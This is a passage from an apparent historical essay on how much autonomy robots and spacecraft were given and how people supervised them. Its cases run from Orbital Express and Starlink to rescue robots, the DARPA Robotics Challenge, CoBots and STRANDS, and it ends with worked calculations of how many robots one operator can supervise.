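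The public summary concentrates on poor testing, poor reviews and an inexperienced team that rejected expert advice, and does not list the missing command link among the root causes. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also criticised the project's failure analysis, which covered navigation components that stopped working but not ones that kept running but performed badly.

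### Orbital Express: removing the approvals one by one

Two years later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) flew Orbital Express, a $300 million test of refuelling and repairing satellites in orbit. Boeing's ASTRO spacecraft was the servicer, and Ball Aerospace's NextSat acted as both the customer and the fuel depot. An Atlas rocket launched the two spacecraft, joined together, on 8 March 2007.

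#### Approval to proceed

At the lowest level of autonomy, ASTRO paused at programmed points in a task until controllers gave it an "approval to proceed". During each pause, controllers could examine the data and decide whether to intervene. Boeing (2007) said in April that the team used these approvals to watch the first operations closely and would need fewer of them later.

Malik (2007) reported in *Prototype Satellites Demonstrate In-Orbit Refueling* that the first fuel transfer, on 1 April, needed 23 approvals. Northrop Grumman (2007), which supplied the refuelling equipment, counts 17 pauses in a complete transfer at this level. The higher figure may include approvals for steps before or after the transfer. By 10 May the team had reduced the pauses to seven, and it planned to remove them all in later transfers.

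Removing a pause moved a step from level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where a human approves the action beforehand, to about level 7, where the spacecraft reports it afterwards. The change did not require giving the spacecraft a new task, so the team had already watched ASTRO perform a step under supervision before letting it continue alone.

Orbital Express introduced free flight just as gradually. While the spacecraft were still connected, ASTRO's robot arm moved NextSat through a series of positions in front of the navigation sensors. *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*, by Howard, Heaton and colleagues, describes one set of movements that deliberately went beyond the sensors' expected limits so that engineers could see how the sensors lost the target and found it again.

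The first free flight took place in early May. After a single command to start, ASTRO released NextSat, backed away to 10 metres, stayed there for a full orbit, then returned and docked. Boeing (2007) reported that the ground did not intervene. Free flight had reached the highest level of autonomy, while refuelling still had seven pauses. One likely reason is that pausing is easier when the two spacecraft are locked together, since in free flight ASTRO had to keep controlling its position while it waited.

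#### A safe mode that did not work

Ground staff had already rescued the mission once. Just after launch, ASTRO had a guidance fault and tried to turn its solar panels towards the Sun, as a spacecraft in safe mode should. It failed because a wheel that controlled its pitch had been installed backwards, so ASTRO moved in the opposite direction to the software's commands.

Controllers gave NextSat control of the joined pair and used its guidance system to point both spacecraft at the Sun. According to SpaceRef's *Orbital Express Demonstration Program March 14, 2007* (2007), they then uploaded corrected software and successfully tested ASTRO's safe mode on 13 March, five days after launch. SpaceNews (2007) judged that the mission might have ended before it began if the two spacecraft had not been connected. ASTRO's automatic protection depended on the faulty part.

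#### Eight days apart

The second rescue came on 11 May, during a test in which ASTRO was to back about 30 metres away from NextSat. The spacecraft were 10 metres apart when the computer that processed ASTRO's navigation sensors failed. According to DARPA's account, quoted in *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007), the onboard fault protection system reacted immediately and put ASTRO on course for a point 120 metres away. The system's first priority was to avoid hitting NextSat.

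As controllers began to respond, ASTRO's control software went into free drift and the two spacecraft coasted apart. Attempts to restart the failed computer did not work, but ASTRO had a second one on board. The mission had carried it as a spare part to show that the robot arm could replace a computer in orbit (Clark, 2007, *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*). The spare took over processing the sensor data.

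ASTRO and NextSat spent eight days between 1 and 6 kilometres apart, much farther than the test called for. Controllers worked out a trajectory to bring ASTRO back towards NextSat. "After that, it was all ASTRO's show," DARPA's programme manager, Fred Kennedy, said in Clark (2007), *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*. ASTRO flew the planned approach to within about 120 metres, then docked without input from the ground.

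Its main sensor for docking was a version of the laser instrument DART had carried. This time it measured distance as well as direction, starting at 150 metres, although engineers had never tested it beyond 100 metres on the ground.

The automatic abort handled the immediate danger, which left no time for discussion, and people then had days to solve a problem for which no procedure existed. DART's collision avoidance had failed to handle its immediate danger, and its operators had no way to attempt a solution themselves. DARPA reviewed the failure for nearly a month before letting ASTRO fly free again in June.

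#### What "fully autonomous" included

Ground staff continued to help until the end. In late June ASTRO chased NextSat from seven kilometres away and caught it with its robot arm, but controllers had to intervene briefly to align the docking ports. In July ASTRO moved more than 400 kilometres away. Its sensors lost NextSat at 310 kilometres, so controllers gave it NextSat's approximate position from the US military's tracking network. ASTRO then found NextSat and returned to within 500 metres.

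*Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012), a presentation for Boeing, lists this as the first fully autonomous rendezvous from such a distance. The flying was fully autonomous, but the search was not. Leinz reports that the mission completed 15 fuel transfers, eight transfers of a battery or computer, and six rendezvous exercises, and met all 23 requirements. Six exercises, one of which ended in an eight-day emergency, are too few to give a useful failure rate. The mission is better evidence that its automatic aborts, approvals and ground support could together cope with serious faults.

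### Decisions too fast or too numerous to approve

EO-1's software took about an hour to analyse a picture and respond, according to Tech Briefs. By then the satellite had travelled more than halfway around the Earth, so it had to wait for a later pass to photograph the place again. JPL's Dynamic Targeting is meant to make the decision before the satellite gets there.

JPL first tested Dynamic Targeting in orbit in July 2025, on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite about the size of a briefcase. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground some 500 kilometres ahead. Onboard software detected clouds in the picture to identify where the view would be clear, and the satellite then turned to photograph only those places as it passed over them. The whole process took less than 90 seconds and allowed CogniSAT-6 to avoid taking cloudy pictures, which EO-1 could only discard afterwards.

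People decided beforehand that the satellite should avoid clouds, and they could check its choices afterwards by comparing the two sets of pictures. The satellite chose targets too quickly for anyone to approve each one. As with AEGIS on the Mars rovers, a wrong choice would have done little harm.

NASA's Starling mission, launched in July 2023, divided decisions among four small satellites. They exchanged data by radio and ran planning software from NASA's Ames Research Center. In one experiment they used GPS signals to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere. Each satellite chose which signals to record, taking into account what the others had found. People set the scientific goal and the rules, and reviewed the choices once the data reached the ground. NASA presented the results mainly as firsts, including the first fully distributed planning on board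 several spacecraft. These show that the method works in orbit, but not how often it fails or how much better its observations are than those from a plan made on Earth.

Collision avoidance is a harder case, because a mistake can destroy a satellite and scatter debris across other orbits. Operators traditionally examine each warning and agree by phone or e-mail on who should move. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. SpaceX said a bug in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing messages about the rising risk.

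Starlink satellites now plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically, using predictions of close approaches sent from the ground. SpaceX's engineers set the level of risk at which a satellite must move, and the company reports the number of manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission every six months. From December 2024 to May 2025 the satellites made 144,404 of them, so operators approving each one would have had to make a decision about every two minutes, day and night.

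The total number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of danger. SpaceX moves its satellites at a far lower collision risk than the one in 10,000 that many operators use, so most of the manoeuvres avoid approaches that would almost certainly have been harmless. Automation also leaves operators with the problem of coordination, because two satellites from different companies may create a new risk if both move to avoid each other. NASA and SpaceX have used the Starling satellites to test ways of coordinating such manoeuvres automatically.

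## Rescue and contest robots: failures by machine and by operator, 2001–2015

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the response at the World Trade Center in September 2001 as the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue. A robot spent less than seven minutes on average inside each gap in the rubble, and its operator had to make sense of a wrecked, unfamiliar space in that time. By comparison, ASTRO's controllers had eight days to work out how to bring it back after it drifted away from NextSat in 2007. Robin Murphy led the University of South Florida team, which was one of the four robot teams and also kept the records.

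### Robots in the rubble of the World Trade Center

Rescue workers wanted to know whether any of the gaps led to the basement, where people might still be alive. Most gaps were less than a metre wide, and some were still on fire. A camera on a pole could see about 2 metres in, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres. Between 11 and 21 September, rescue workers called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those call-outs, in eight gaps. They found several sets of human remains but no survivors.

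People teleoperated all the robots. Researchers had already demonstrated software that let a robot turn itself upright or that marked heat and skin colour in its images, but none of it ran on the robots used in the rubble. The most common type, the Inuktun, was about the size of a shoebox and received power and commands through a cable.

#### Two people for one robot

The cable needed its own handler. On an average run, the handler pulled it about eight times to keep it from tangling and nine times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the gap. This came to more than two actions a minute, not counting the driving.

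The Solem, the only wireless robot on the pile in those days, ran with a safety rope, which the team used to turn it upright when it flipped over. Seven minutes into the run, the radio link failed, and the rope broke as the team tried to pull the robot out. The Solem had no onboard computer that could have driven it back to where it last had a signal, and the team never recovered it.

A second person also helps with the search itself. *Up from the Rubble*, which uses data from three disasters and nine field exercises, reports that two operators working together are nine times more likely to find a victim than one working alone. If this compares probabilities, a lone operator found the victim at most 11 percent of the time, so the ratio is high partly because lone operators did poorly. Most robotics research had assumed one operator per robot.

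The operators' main difficulty was understanding the robot's surroundings. In a field study by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its environment than steering. They struggled to fit the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and compensated by talking to team members there.

#### What operators missed on camera

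The Inuktun's camera sat a few centimetres above the ground and gave a narrow view with no depth information. Loose paper and other debris blocked the robots' cameras for an average of 18 percent of each run.

Researchers who analyzed the videotapes divided operator errors into mistakes, in which the operator chose the wrong action, and slips, in which the operator chose the right action but carried it out badly. The most common mistake, adjusting the headlights, took up about 10 percent of the Inuktuns' running time. Experienced operators kept doing this although they knew that the camera automatically cancelled out the change. They told the researchers they were trying anything that might give them a better view. The slips included about one collision in every four runs. For another 9 percent of the time, the robot was stuck on top of a piece of rubble or in the wrong shape for the terrain.

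Nobody can count the operators' most serious errors, the things they missed, because there was no independent record of what the gaps contained. One recording shows a torso, a head and a hand. Task force members watched it repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tape later. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for this work, especially when people are exhausted.

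### How ground robots fail in the field

Jennifer Carlson, a student of Murphy's, later collected data on failures at other sites. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies of 15 robot models in rescue or military work. One study covered the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and eight were field tests by a military test office.

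Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, classified 44 representative failures from 13 studies as physical or human. Physical failures occur in the robot's equipment, such as its tracks, arms, control system or radio. Human failures are mistakes or slips. Carlson and Murphy also call a failure terminal if it ends the mission and non-terminal if it only delays or degrades the mission. Under this scheme, people who pushed RoboX out of position at Expo.02 caused a human failure, even though the symptom appeared in the software.

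The robots' mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The 13 robots in regular use averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50 percent of the time, so the average repair must have taken longer than the average period of operation. The tracks, wheels and chassis caused 42 percent of the field robots' failures, and the control system caused 29 percent.

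Two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies were repairable in the field. According to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, Carlson defines a failure as field-repairable if it can be repaired in favourable conditions with the equipment that normally accompanies the robot. In one study, 94 percent of failures stopped the robot's task until someone finished the repair.

One night at the World Trade Center shows how much these figures depend on the definitions. In a 12-hour shift, a team spent only 13 minutes searching, and both of its robots failed. Team members had to fetch a third robot from a convention centre four miles away and take it apart for spares. The MTBF was 6 hours if counted over the whole shift, but six and a half minutes if counted over the time spent searching.

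Carlson found slips more common than mistakes, but the 44 cases were chosen as examples, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all failures people caused. In the interview *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, Murphy later estimated that about 51 percent of the 13 robot failures that had ended a mission across 34 disasters involved human error. With so few cases, reclassifying a single failure would change the share by about 8 percentage points. Murphy also traced these errors back to the designers, so "operator error" describes what happened last rather than who was responsible.

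### The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, 2015

In June 2015, about two dozen teams competed with their robots in Pomona, California, in the finals of a DARPA contest. On each of two days, a robot had one hour to attempt eight tasks worth a point each. It had to drive a car, get out, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, complete a surprise task such as pushing down a switch, cross rough ground or debris, and climb stairs.

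The operators sat out of sight in a garage. If a robot fell or got stuck, its team could ask for a reset, and people would physically rescue it. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that safety ropes had caught falling robots at the trials in December 2013. The finals did not allow these ropes, so mistakes that were harmless at the trials could wreck a robot.

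#### A link too slow for steering

DARPA limited communication to imitate a disaster site. During the indoor tasks, it interrupted the fast link that carried pictures and left a permanent link of roughly 9,600 bits per second. At that rate, a compressed 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds to send, but an operator could still send a short command, such as where to place a foot.

Some teams also lost contact with their robots when the connection was supposed to be working. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that one robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes without a connection while the clock ran. Carnegie Mellon's robot CHIMP lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Both teams could have programmed a response in advance, such as having CHIMP stop the car by itself.

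#### Five levels of control

Across the teams, operators wanted five kinds of command and a quick way to switch between them. Applied to the valve, they would look like this:

| Operator specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Movement of a joint | Bend the elbow by 5 degrees |
| Movement in space | Move the hand 3 cm to the left |
| A target for a hand or foot | Grasp the rim here |
| Settings for a task | Turn the valve more slowly |
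| A task or part of one | Turn the valve |

The joint Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon team (WPI-CMU) used Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. For the valve task, the operator moved the robot close to the valve and drew a line across it in a camera image. Software then calculated the valve's exact position. In the car, the operator steered, but pressing the accelerator by remotely controlling the robot's ankle was too difficult, so software kept the speed steady.

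According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. The Atlas robots balanced by themselves. Software planned their footsteps, and operators could correct them. None could have carried out an order like "turn valve 204" by finding the valve on a map and choosing a suitable method.

#### Falls, resets and operator errors

The retrospective combines videos with the teams' voluntary reports of what went wrong. All of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. The reports also describe many other causes:

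| Team | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC, a Florida institute | Two falls on the first day | Operator error, and a software bug that contributed to a fall on the stairs |
| MIT | A fall broke a forearm, and the damage weakened the second day's run | Operator errors on the first day |
| AIST-NEDO, from Japan | Fell while leaving the rough ground | A 4 cm error in the estimated height of the ground |
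| KAIST, the South Korean winner | Trouble with the drill | A slightly longer drill bit than in practice |
| WPI-CMU | Failed the drill task twice without falling | A program design error and a broken forearm |

IHMC's robot fell again after completing its second run. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, the team in the garage started a programmed victory walk. The robot, its hip damaged from the day before, lurched to one side, but its operators could not hear the crowd shouting.

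WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. It scored 14 of 16 points, but Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* does not list it in the top six. Teams with equal points were ranked by time, and WPI-CMU had chosen to go slowly. Its first run ended only about 30 seconds before the limit. CHIMP finished third after completing all eight tasks in 55 minutes and 15 seconds, despite several mishaps (Spice, 2015, *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge*).

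The teams would have ranked differently in a real disaster. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a rescue robot is useless if people have to rescue it. They think that, of the teams that tried all the tasks, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful, or even survived, in a place people could not enter.

Atkeson and colleagues call operator errors the biggest enemy of performance at the finals. Their retrospective does not count all the errors by cause, so this is a judgement rather than a measured share. They also belonged to the team whose cautious strategy the retrospective supports. The evidence does show that errors were common even among the best operators. They found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but trying to finish quickly caused problems for the operators.

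### Why more autonomy did not simply mean better results

When Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams how much autonomy they had used, the answers were surprisingly similar, particularly among the leading Atlas teams. Autonomy therefore can't explain much of the difference in the teams' scores, although some Japanese newspapers blamed a lack of it for their country's disappointing results.

Team NimbRo, the clearest exception, finished fourth with more direct control than its rivals, according to The Robot Report, and nine people controlled its robot during different tasks. The robot also had wheels on its legs, an advantage on a flat floor, so the result does not prove that direct control was better. IHMC came second with a sliding scale of autonomy, in which a person took over when the robot was stuck or predicted trouble.

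Automation could also create work for the operator. WPI-CMU used a general-purpose program to plan arm movements, but it was slow and often produced unusable plans, so a person had to check each one carefully. The team later wished it had prepared the movements in advance and adjusted them to the object's position. Automatic speed control in the car took over a well-defined job that people did badly, and the team credits it with making driving reliable.

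Later drone data suggest that autonomy may change the kind of error more than the number. Murphy, Manzini and Peres, in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, examined the logs of 34 missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and found 51 human errors, spread over 31 of the missions.

| | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|
| Missions (three used both) | 20 | 17 |
| Errors in configuring or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
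| Errors in following procedures | 22 | 13 |
| Errors per mission | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Pilots made far fewer control errors when software flew the drone, but they still had to choose the right program, check the recordings and label the files. The comparison is rough because most autonomous flights were for mapping, while most manual ones were for inspecting damage.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

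Atkeson and colleagues think better interaction between people and robots is the most cost-effective way to improve performance. They want interfaces without typing or check boxes, and suggest the best might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button".

This conflicts with their finding that operators wanted five levels of control. WPI-CMU needed direct teleoperation for the surprise tasks. On the first day, its operators also noticed that the robot had placed a foot across two concrete blocks, so they stopped it and worked out a way to recover. Two buttons would not have been enough for the surprise tasks or the recovery. The evidence better supports removing controls that accomplish nothing, like the headlight adjustment at the World Trade Center, and keeping the detailed ones out of the way until something goes wrong. No team compared a simple and a complex interface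 on the same robot.

#### Checking what a command does to the robot's balance

The best-documented remedy is software that stops a robot before it pushes itself over. In Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *No Falls, No Resets*, the WPI-CMU team explains its method, which extends a standard measure called the capture point. This is roughly the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. The team added a term for outside forces. Leaving out a correction for errors in the robot's modelled centre of mass, the formula is:

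corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg)

Here c is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, v is the centre's horizontal speed and z its height, g is gravity, F is the estimated horizontal force and m is the robot's mass. If a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass one metre up sways at 10 centimetres per second, the second term moves the capture point by 3 centimetres. If the robot stands still while a jammed tool pushes it with a steady force of 60 newtons, the second term is zero, but the third moves the capture point by 4 centimetres, a shift that the ordinary capture point would not include.

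When the corrected point left a safe area around the robot's feet, the software cancelled the arm movement and froze the pose, while the balance program kept running. During the second run, a forearm failed as the robot began to cut the wall. The drill wedged in the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator then freed it. The team credits the system with preventing two falls at the finals.

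Freezing a robot works only if it can hold still safely. WPI-CMU's robot took four seconds per step so that it could pause at any point in its walk. The team switched off fall detection while the robot climbed out of the car, because the robot had no reliable way to recover automatically there.

IHMC's version first warned the operator with a beep, which began when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off and quickened as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms and deleted the waiting commands. IHMC reported that this prevented some falls and that operators no longer had to triple-check every movement for collisions. IHMC also found that when a fall was not fatal, its robot walked faster and fell less often because the operators' attitudes changed. WPI-CMU had succeeded by going slowly, so caution alone does not explain either team's record, but both teams had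 software that caught some harmful commands.

#### Practice, roles and rest

Boston Engineering's *Summary of Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Research and Findings* (2022), based on the DARPA contest, found that success depended on high levels of technique and training. It recommends using fewer operators or dividing their work by function. NimbRo's fourth place with nine people fits the second recommendation better than the first. The field result on pairs searching for victims is stronger evidence for a second person, if that person has a job to do.

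Practice helped, but operators who had trained for months still made errors at the finals. Fear of damaging the robots also limited what teams could rehearse. WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most tasks at the official rehearsal because safety ropes were not allowed, and WPI-CMU's robot climbed the full staircase for the first time during the contest.

Fatigue can also undo training. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes a drone team at the Kilauea volcano in 2018 that had to repeat a routine mapping flight twice before it got usable pictures. The crew presumed that a member had made a set-up error, and Murphy notes that the only change from the previous days was their lack of sleep. Murphy recommends rest periods, a place to warm up before the mission, and no new software during an emergency, but concedes that all three may be impossible in an emergency.

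Every squad sent out after Hurricane Ian had trained or deployed within the previous year, and each received a slip of paper showing how to label its files. Squads still mislabelled data from 27 of the 34 missions, which delayed its use in planning the rescue. Software that filled in the mission name automatically would probably have prevented more of these errors than another reminder.

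## Robots that ask for help and operators who watch many, 1998–2026

Every robot at the DARPA finals had a crew of operators, and NimbRo's had nine. An office or a delivery company can't afford a crew for each robot, so it needs robots that mostly work alone and one helper who can serve many of them. Carnegie Mellon's museum robots had already paged people for help after a failure. Researchers then began to study how robots could plan for help and how much help one person could give.

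### Adjustable autonomy for a Mars base

In 1998, Gregory Dorais and colleagues from NASA's Ames and Johnson centres described the software they thought a crewed base on Mars would need. A small crew would depend on a lot of machinery, much of which had to run unattended. But the crew would want to take over any part of it, for a repair or an experiment, without switching off the rest. The group called this adjustable autonomy. Barney Pell, one of its members, had worked on a similar idea, variable autonomy, for Remote Agent.

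The group listed several things that could change when the level of autonomy changed:

- how complex a command the machine accepts, from "open this valve" to "keep the air breathable"
- how many of its subsystems it controls by itself
- how long it works before it has to report to somebody
- when it may override a person

The last item goes further than most systems in this history. If an astronaut working on an air pump forgets to turn it back on, the software might be right to turn it on itself.

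The Johnson engineers had some practical experience of this. In 1997 four people lived for 91 days in a sealed chamber at the centre, while software with a planner, an executive and a control layer managed the exchange of gases with a second chamber where wheat was growing. When a person takes over a single task, the software has to track which valves that person controls, avoid sending those valves conflicting commands, and update its state afterwards.

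### Sliding autonomy in assembly

In the mid-2000s a group at Carnegie Mellon, including Reid Simmons, Sanjiv Singh, Brennan Sellner and Frederik Heger, measured what such mixtures achieve. Its robots assembled a structure from beams and connecting nodes. No robot could do this alone, and one of them mainly supplied camera views for the others. The group called its method sliding autonomy and compared four arrangements:

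- **Full teleoperation.** The operator controlled the robots throughout.
- **Full autonomy.** The robots worked without an operator.
- **System-initiative sliding autonomy.** The operator stepped in only when the robots asked.
- **Mixed-initiative sliding autonomy.** The robots could ask, and the operator could also take over at any time.

Autonomy was fast but failed most often, and teleoperation was reliable but slow. The two approaches that mixed them were nearly as reliable as teleoperation and kept much of the speed of autonomy.

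A calculation shows why. Suppose the software needs four minutes to attach a beam and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while an operator working alone needs ten minutes and succeeds 98 percent of the time. When the software fails, the operator needs one minute to understand the scene and six more to finish the job.

| | Software alone | Operator alone | Software first, then the operator if it fails |
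|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per beam | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Operator's time per beam | None | 10 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Success per beam | 80% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Chance of attaching ten beams in a row | 11% | 82% | 96% |

In this imaginary case the mixture is more reliable than the operator alone, because each beam gets two attempts. Real robots do less well, because a failed attempt may bend or jam a part, and the software may not notice the failure.

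The robots also had to decide when to ask for help. They modeled how well they and the operator performed each subtask, and used the model to estimate whether trying again or asking for help would probably finish the job sooner. A robot might therefore keep trying a step that the operator also found difficult, but ask early for help with one that people did easily.

The minute operators spend understanding the scene is a large part of their work, a problem Bainbridge had already described in control rooms. The group ran a second experiment only to compare how quickly operators understood the scene with different screen layouts.

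### CoBot and the people at the lift

The CoBots, office robots at Carnegie Mellon, relied on help from people who were not their operators. Manuela Veloso's group built them without arms, so they could carry a package between floors but could not press the lift button. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction*, proposed that robots and humans should make up for each other's limitations. In their example, a robot escorts a visitor who doesn't know the building. The robot plans the route and, when it is unsure exactly where it is, can ask the visitor to confirm its position. The visitor can also open doors and read the numbers on them.

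From 2011, people in the building could book the robots on a website to deliver mail, collect printouts or escort a guest. To travel between floors, a CoBot asked someone near the lift to press the call button, say when a lift had arrived and which one it was, and then press the button for the floor the robot needed.

#### Whom to ask, and when

At a busy lift, the robot could wait for someone to walk past. When nobody came, it had to choose between waiting longer and going to an office to interrupt someone, who would then have to walk back to the lift with it. Veloso's group surveyed people in the building about how far they were willing to walk, when they minded being interrupted and how often they would help. The planning software used the answers to choose whether to wait or visit an office, and which office to visit, aiming to limit both the delay to the task and the number of interruptions.

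The availability of helpers could also change the robot's route. Suppose people pass a nearby lift at random times, once every five minutes on average, and pass another lift, a minute farther away, once a minute on average. The robot would wait an average of five minutes at the first lift. It would spend one extra minute driving to the second and an average of one minute waiting there, so the longer route would save three minutes on average.

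When nobody helped a CoBot get past an obstacle, it waited about three minutes and then sent an e-mail giving its location and asking to be rescued. Veloso said this happened only a few times a year. MIT Technology Review's *next generation robot needs your help* reports that these e-mails went to the whole office, and quotes Veloso as saying that, to be fully autonomous, the robots "have to be in an 'asking for help' mode."

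That use of "autonomous" is reasonable if it means that the robot manages its own shortcomings. It also affects the statistics, because rescuing a CoBot after an e-mail counts as an intervention but pressing a lift button for it doesn't. The button press is part of the plan, although the delivery would fail without it.

#### A thousand kilometres

On 18 November 2014, four CoBots reached a combined 1,000 kilometres of autonomous navigation, a target the group had set three years earlier (Biswas and Veloso, 2016, *The 1,000-km challenge*). The full record covers 1,006.1 kilometres and 1,279.5 hours over 3,199 runs, an average of 315 metres and 24 minutes per run.

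The distance the robots travelled is strong evidence that their localization worked, which Biswas and Veloso set out to evaluate. It is weaker evidence that they were independent of people, since it doesn't measure how many buttons people pressed for them. In *CoBots*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2015) attribute the robots' robustness partly to their requests for help, along with better localization and a scheduler that could pass a delivery from one robot to another.

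### STRANDS: 28 days without an expert

The CoBots could not charge themselves, so no run could last longer than a battery charge. The European STRANDS project instead aimed for a single run lasting weeks. Its robots patrolled offices of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England, where they checked whether fire exits had been left open and looked for people moving in unusual ways. They also worked in a large care home in Vienna, where they guided visitors, displayed the daily menu and accompanied walking therapy.

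*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) measured the time until a robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed "unrequested expert intervention", meaning a repair that the people on site could not easily make themselves.

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 28 days |
| Total running time | 21 days | 21 days | 27 days | 35 days |
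| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Distance | 28 km | 21 km | 23 km | 44 km |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The average run lengthened from 28 hours in 2014 to almost nine days in 2015. Crashes and deadlocks in the project's own software had ended most of the earlier runs. The team made each program depend less on the others and had the system restart programs that crashed or stopped sending data. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's software, four because of problems with other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

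Nine days matches the best figure for the Pittsburgh museum robots, which also included nights on the charger. The STRANDS robots worked for only part of their running time, because they could usually work only during office hours and spent about half of those on tasks. If the 28 days included 20 working days with ten permitted hours each, the robot was busy for roughly 100 of its 672 hours.

#### The help that did not count

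The measure excludes help that a robot asked for if anyone on site could give it. The robots often asked for help. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety circuit cut power to the wheels, and the robot used its screen and voice to ask someone to push it clear. After other navigation failures, the robot first waited and tried again or reversed back along its path, and asked for help if it was still stuck.

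| Failure, both 2015 deployments | Successful recoveries | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 177 | 148 |
| No path found | 707 | 993 |
| Stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the robot then went for a minute or a metre without another failure. The 177 recoveries from bumper contacts alone come to almost three a day, and nearly all needed a person. Across all three kinds of failure, the robots had one successful recovery for every 75 metres they drove. Simply trying again had worked very well for Chips, but driving the motors harder on carpet succeeded only 6 percent of the time.

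*Robotic Reliability Engineering*, a later paper on another robot, summarises the STRANDS record as a few weeks of autonomy "without intervention". It should say "without expert intervention". A care home can rely on the 28 days to judge whether it would have to call a technician, but the table is more useful for judging how often its nurses would have to push the robot.

The robots learned to need less help by recording how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through, then preferring routes that had worked at that time of day. They had the most trouble near doors and desks, and a robot that stays in one building for weeks has time to learn this pattern.

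The robot in that later paper was TritonBot, a receptionist and guide at the University of California San Diego. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robotic Reliability Engineering* that the computer running the robot also handled the connection for manual driving. When its Bluetooth software failed, the developers could no longer drive the robot, and when its network failed, they could not log in to find out why. RoboX had avoided part of this problem with a separate chip that could stop the motors.

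### Neglect time and interaction time

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University published a way to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. It uses two quantities:

- **Neglect time (NT)** is how long a robot works acceptably without attention.
- **Interaction time (IT)** is how long each contact takes, including the time the operator needs to understand the situation.

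A robot alternates between the two. While it works alone for the neglect time, the operator is free to attend to others, and each of those takes up one interaction time. The operator can therefore fit in NT/IT other robots before the first one needs attention again. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

A delivery robot that drives for 19 minutes between requests and needs one minute of help each time has a fan-out of 19/1 + 1 = 20. If the operator needs another 30 seconds to work out where the robot is, the fan-out drops to 19/1.5 + 1, or about 14. Halving the interaction time raises the fan-out as much as doubling the neglect time, so improving the operator's screen can raise it as much as improving the robot.

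"Acceptably" leaves room for judgement. It may be acceptable for a robot to stand on a wide pavement for several minutes, but not in the middle of a crossing for even ten seconds.

#### When two robots call at once

The formula assumes that the robots never need help at the same time. With 20 of them, the operator would always finish helping one just as the next one called. Real requests come at irregular times, so some robots have to wait.

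The size of the queue can be calculated. Assume that each robot calls at random, after 19 minutes on average, and that the length of each contact also varies at random around one minute:

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 48% | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 minutes |

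At the calculated fan-out of 20, a robot waits three minutes for one minute of help, and on average three or four robots are standing still. Even then, the operator has some idle time, because robots that are already waiting can't make new requests. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later added such waiting times to the fan-out formula for people who supervise drones, including the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help.

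When two operators share 40 robots instead of each watching 20, the average wait falls from 3.1 minutes to 2.1, because a robot has to queue only when both operators are busy.

Even this calculation is optimistic because it treats the requests as independent. A burst water main, a heavy shower or a failed phone mast affects many robots at once. If ten robots call at the same moment and each needs a minute, the last one waits nine minutes. Requests also cluster at lunchtime, when more robots are out and the pavements are more crowded.

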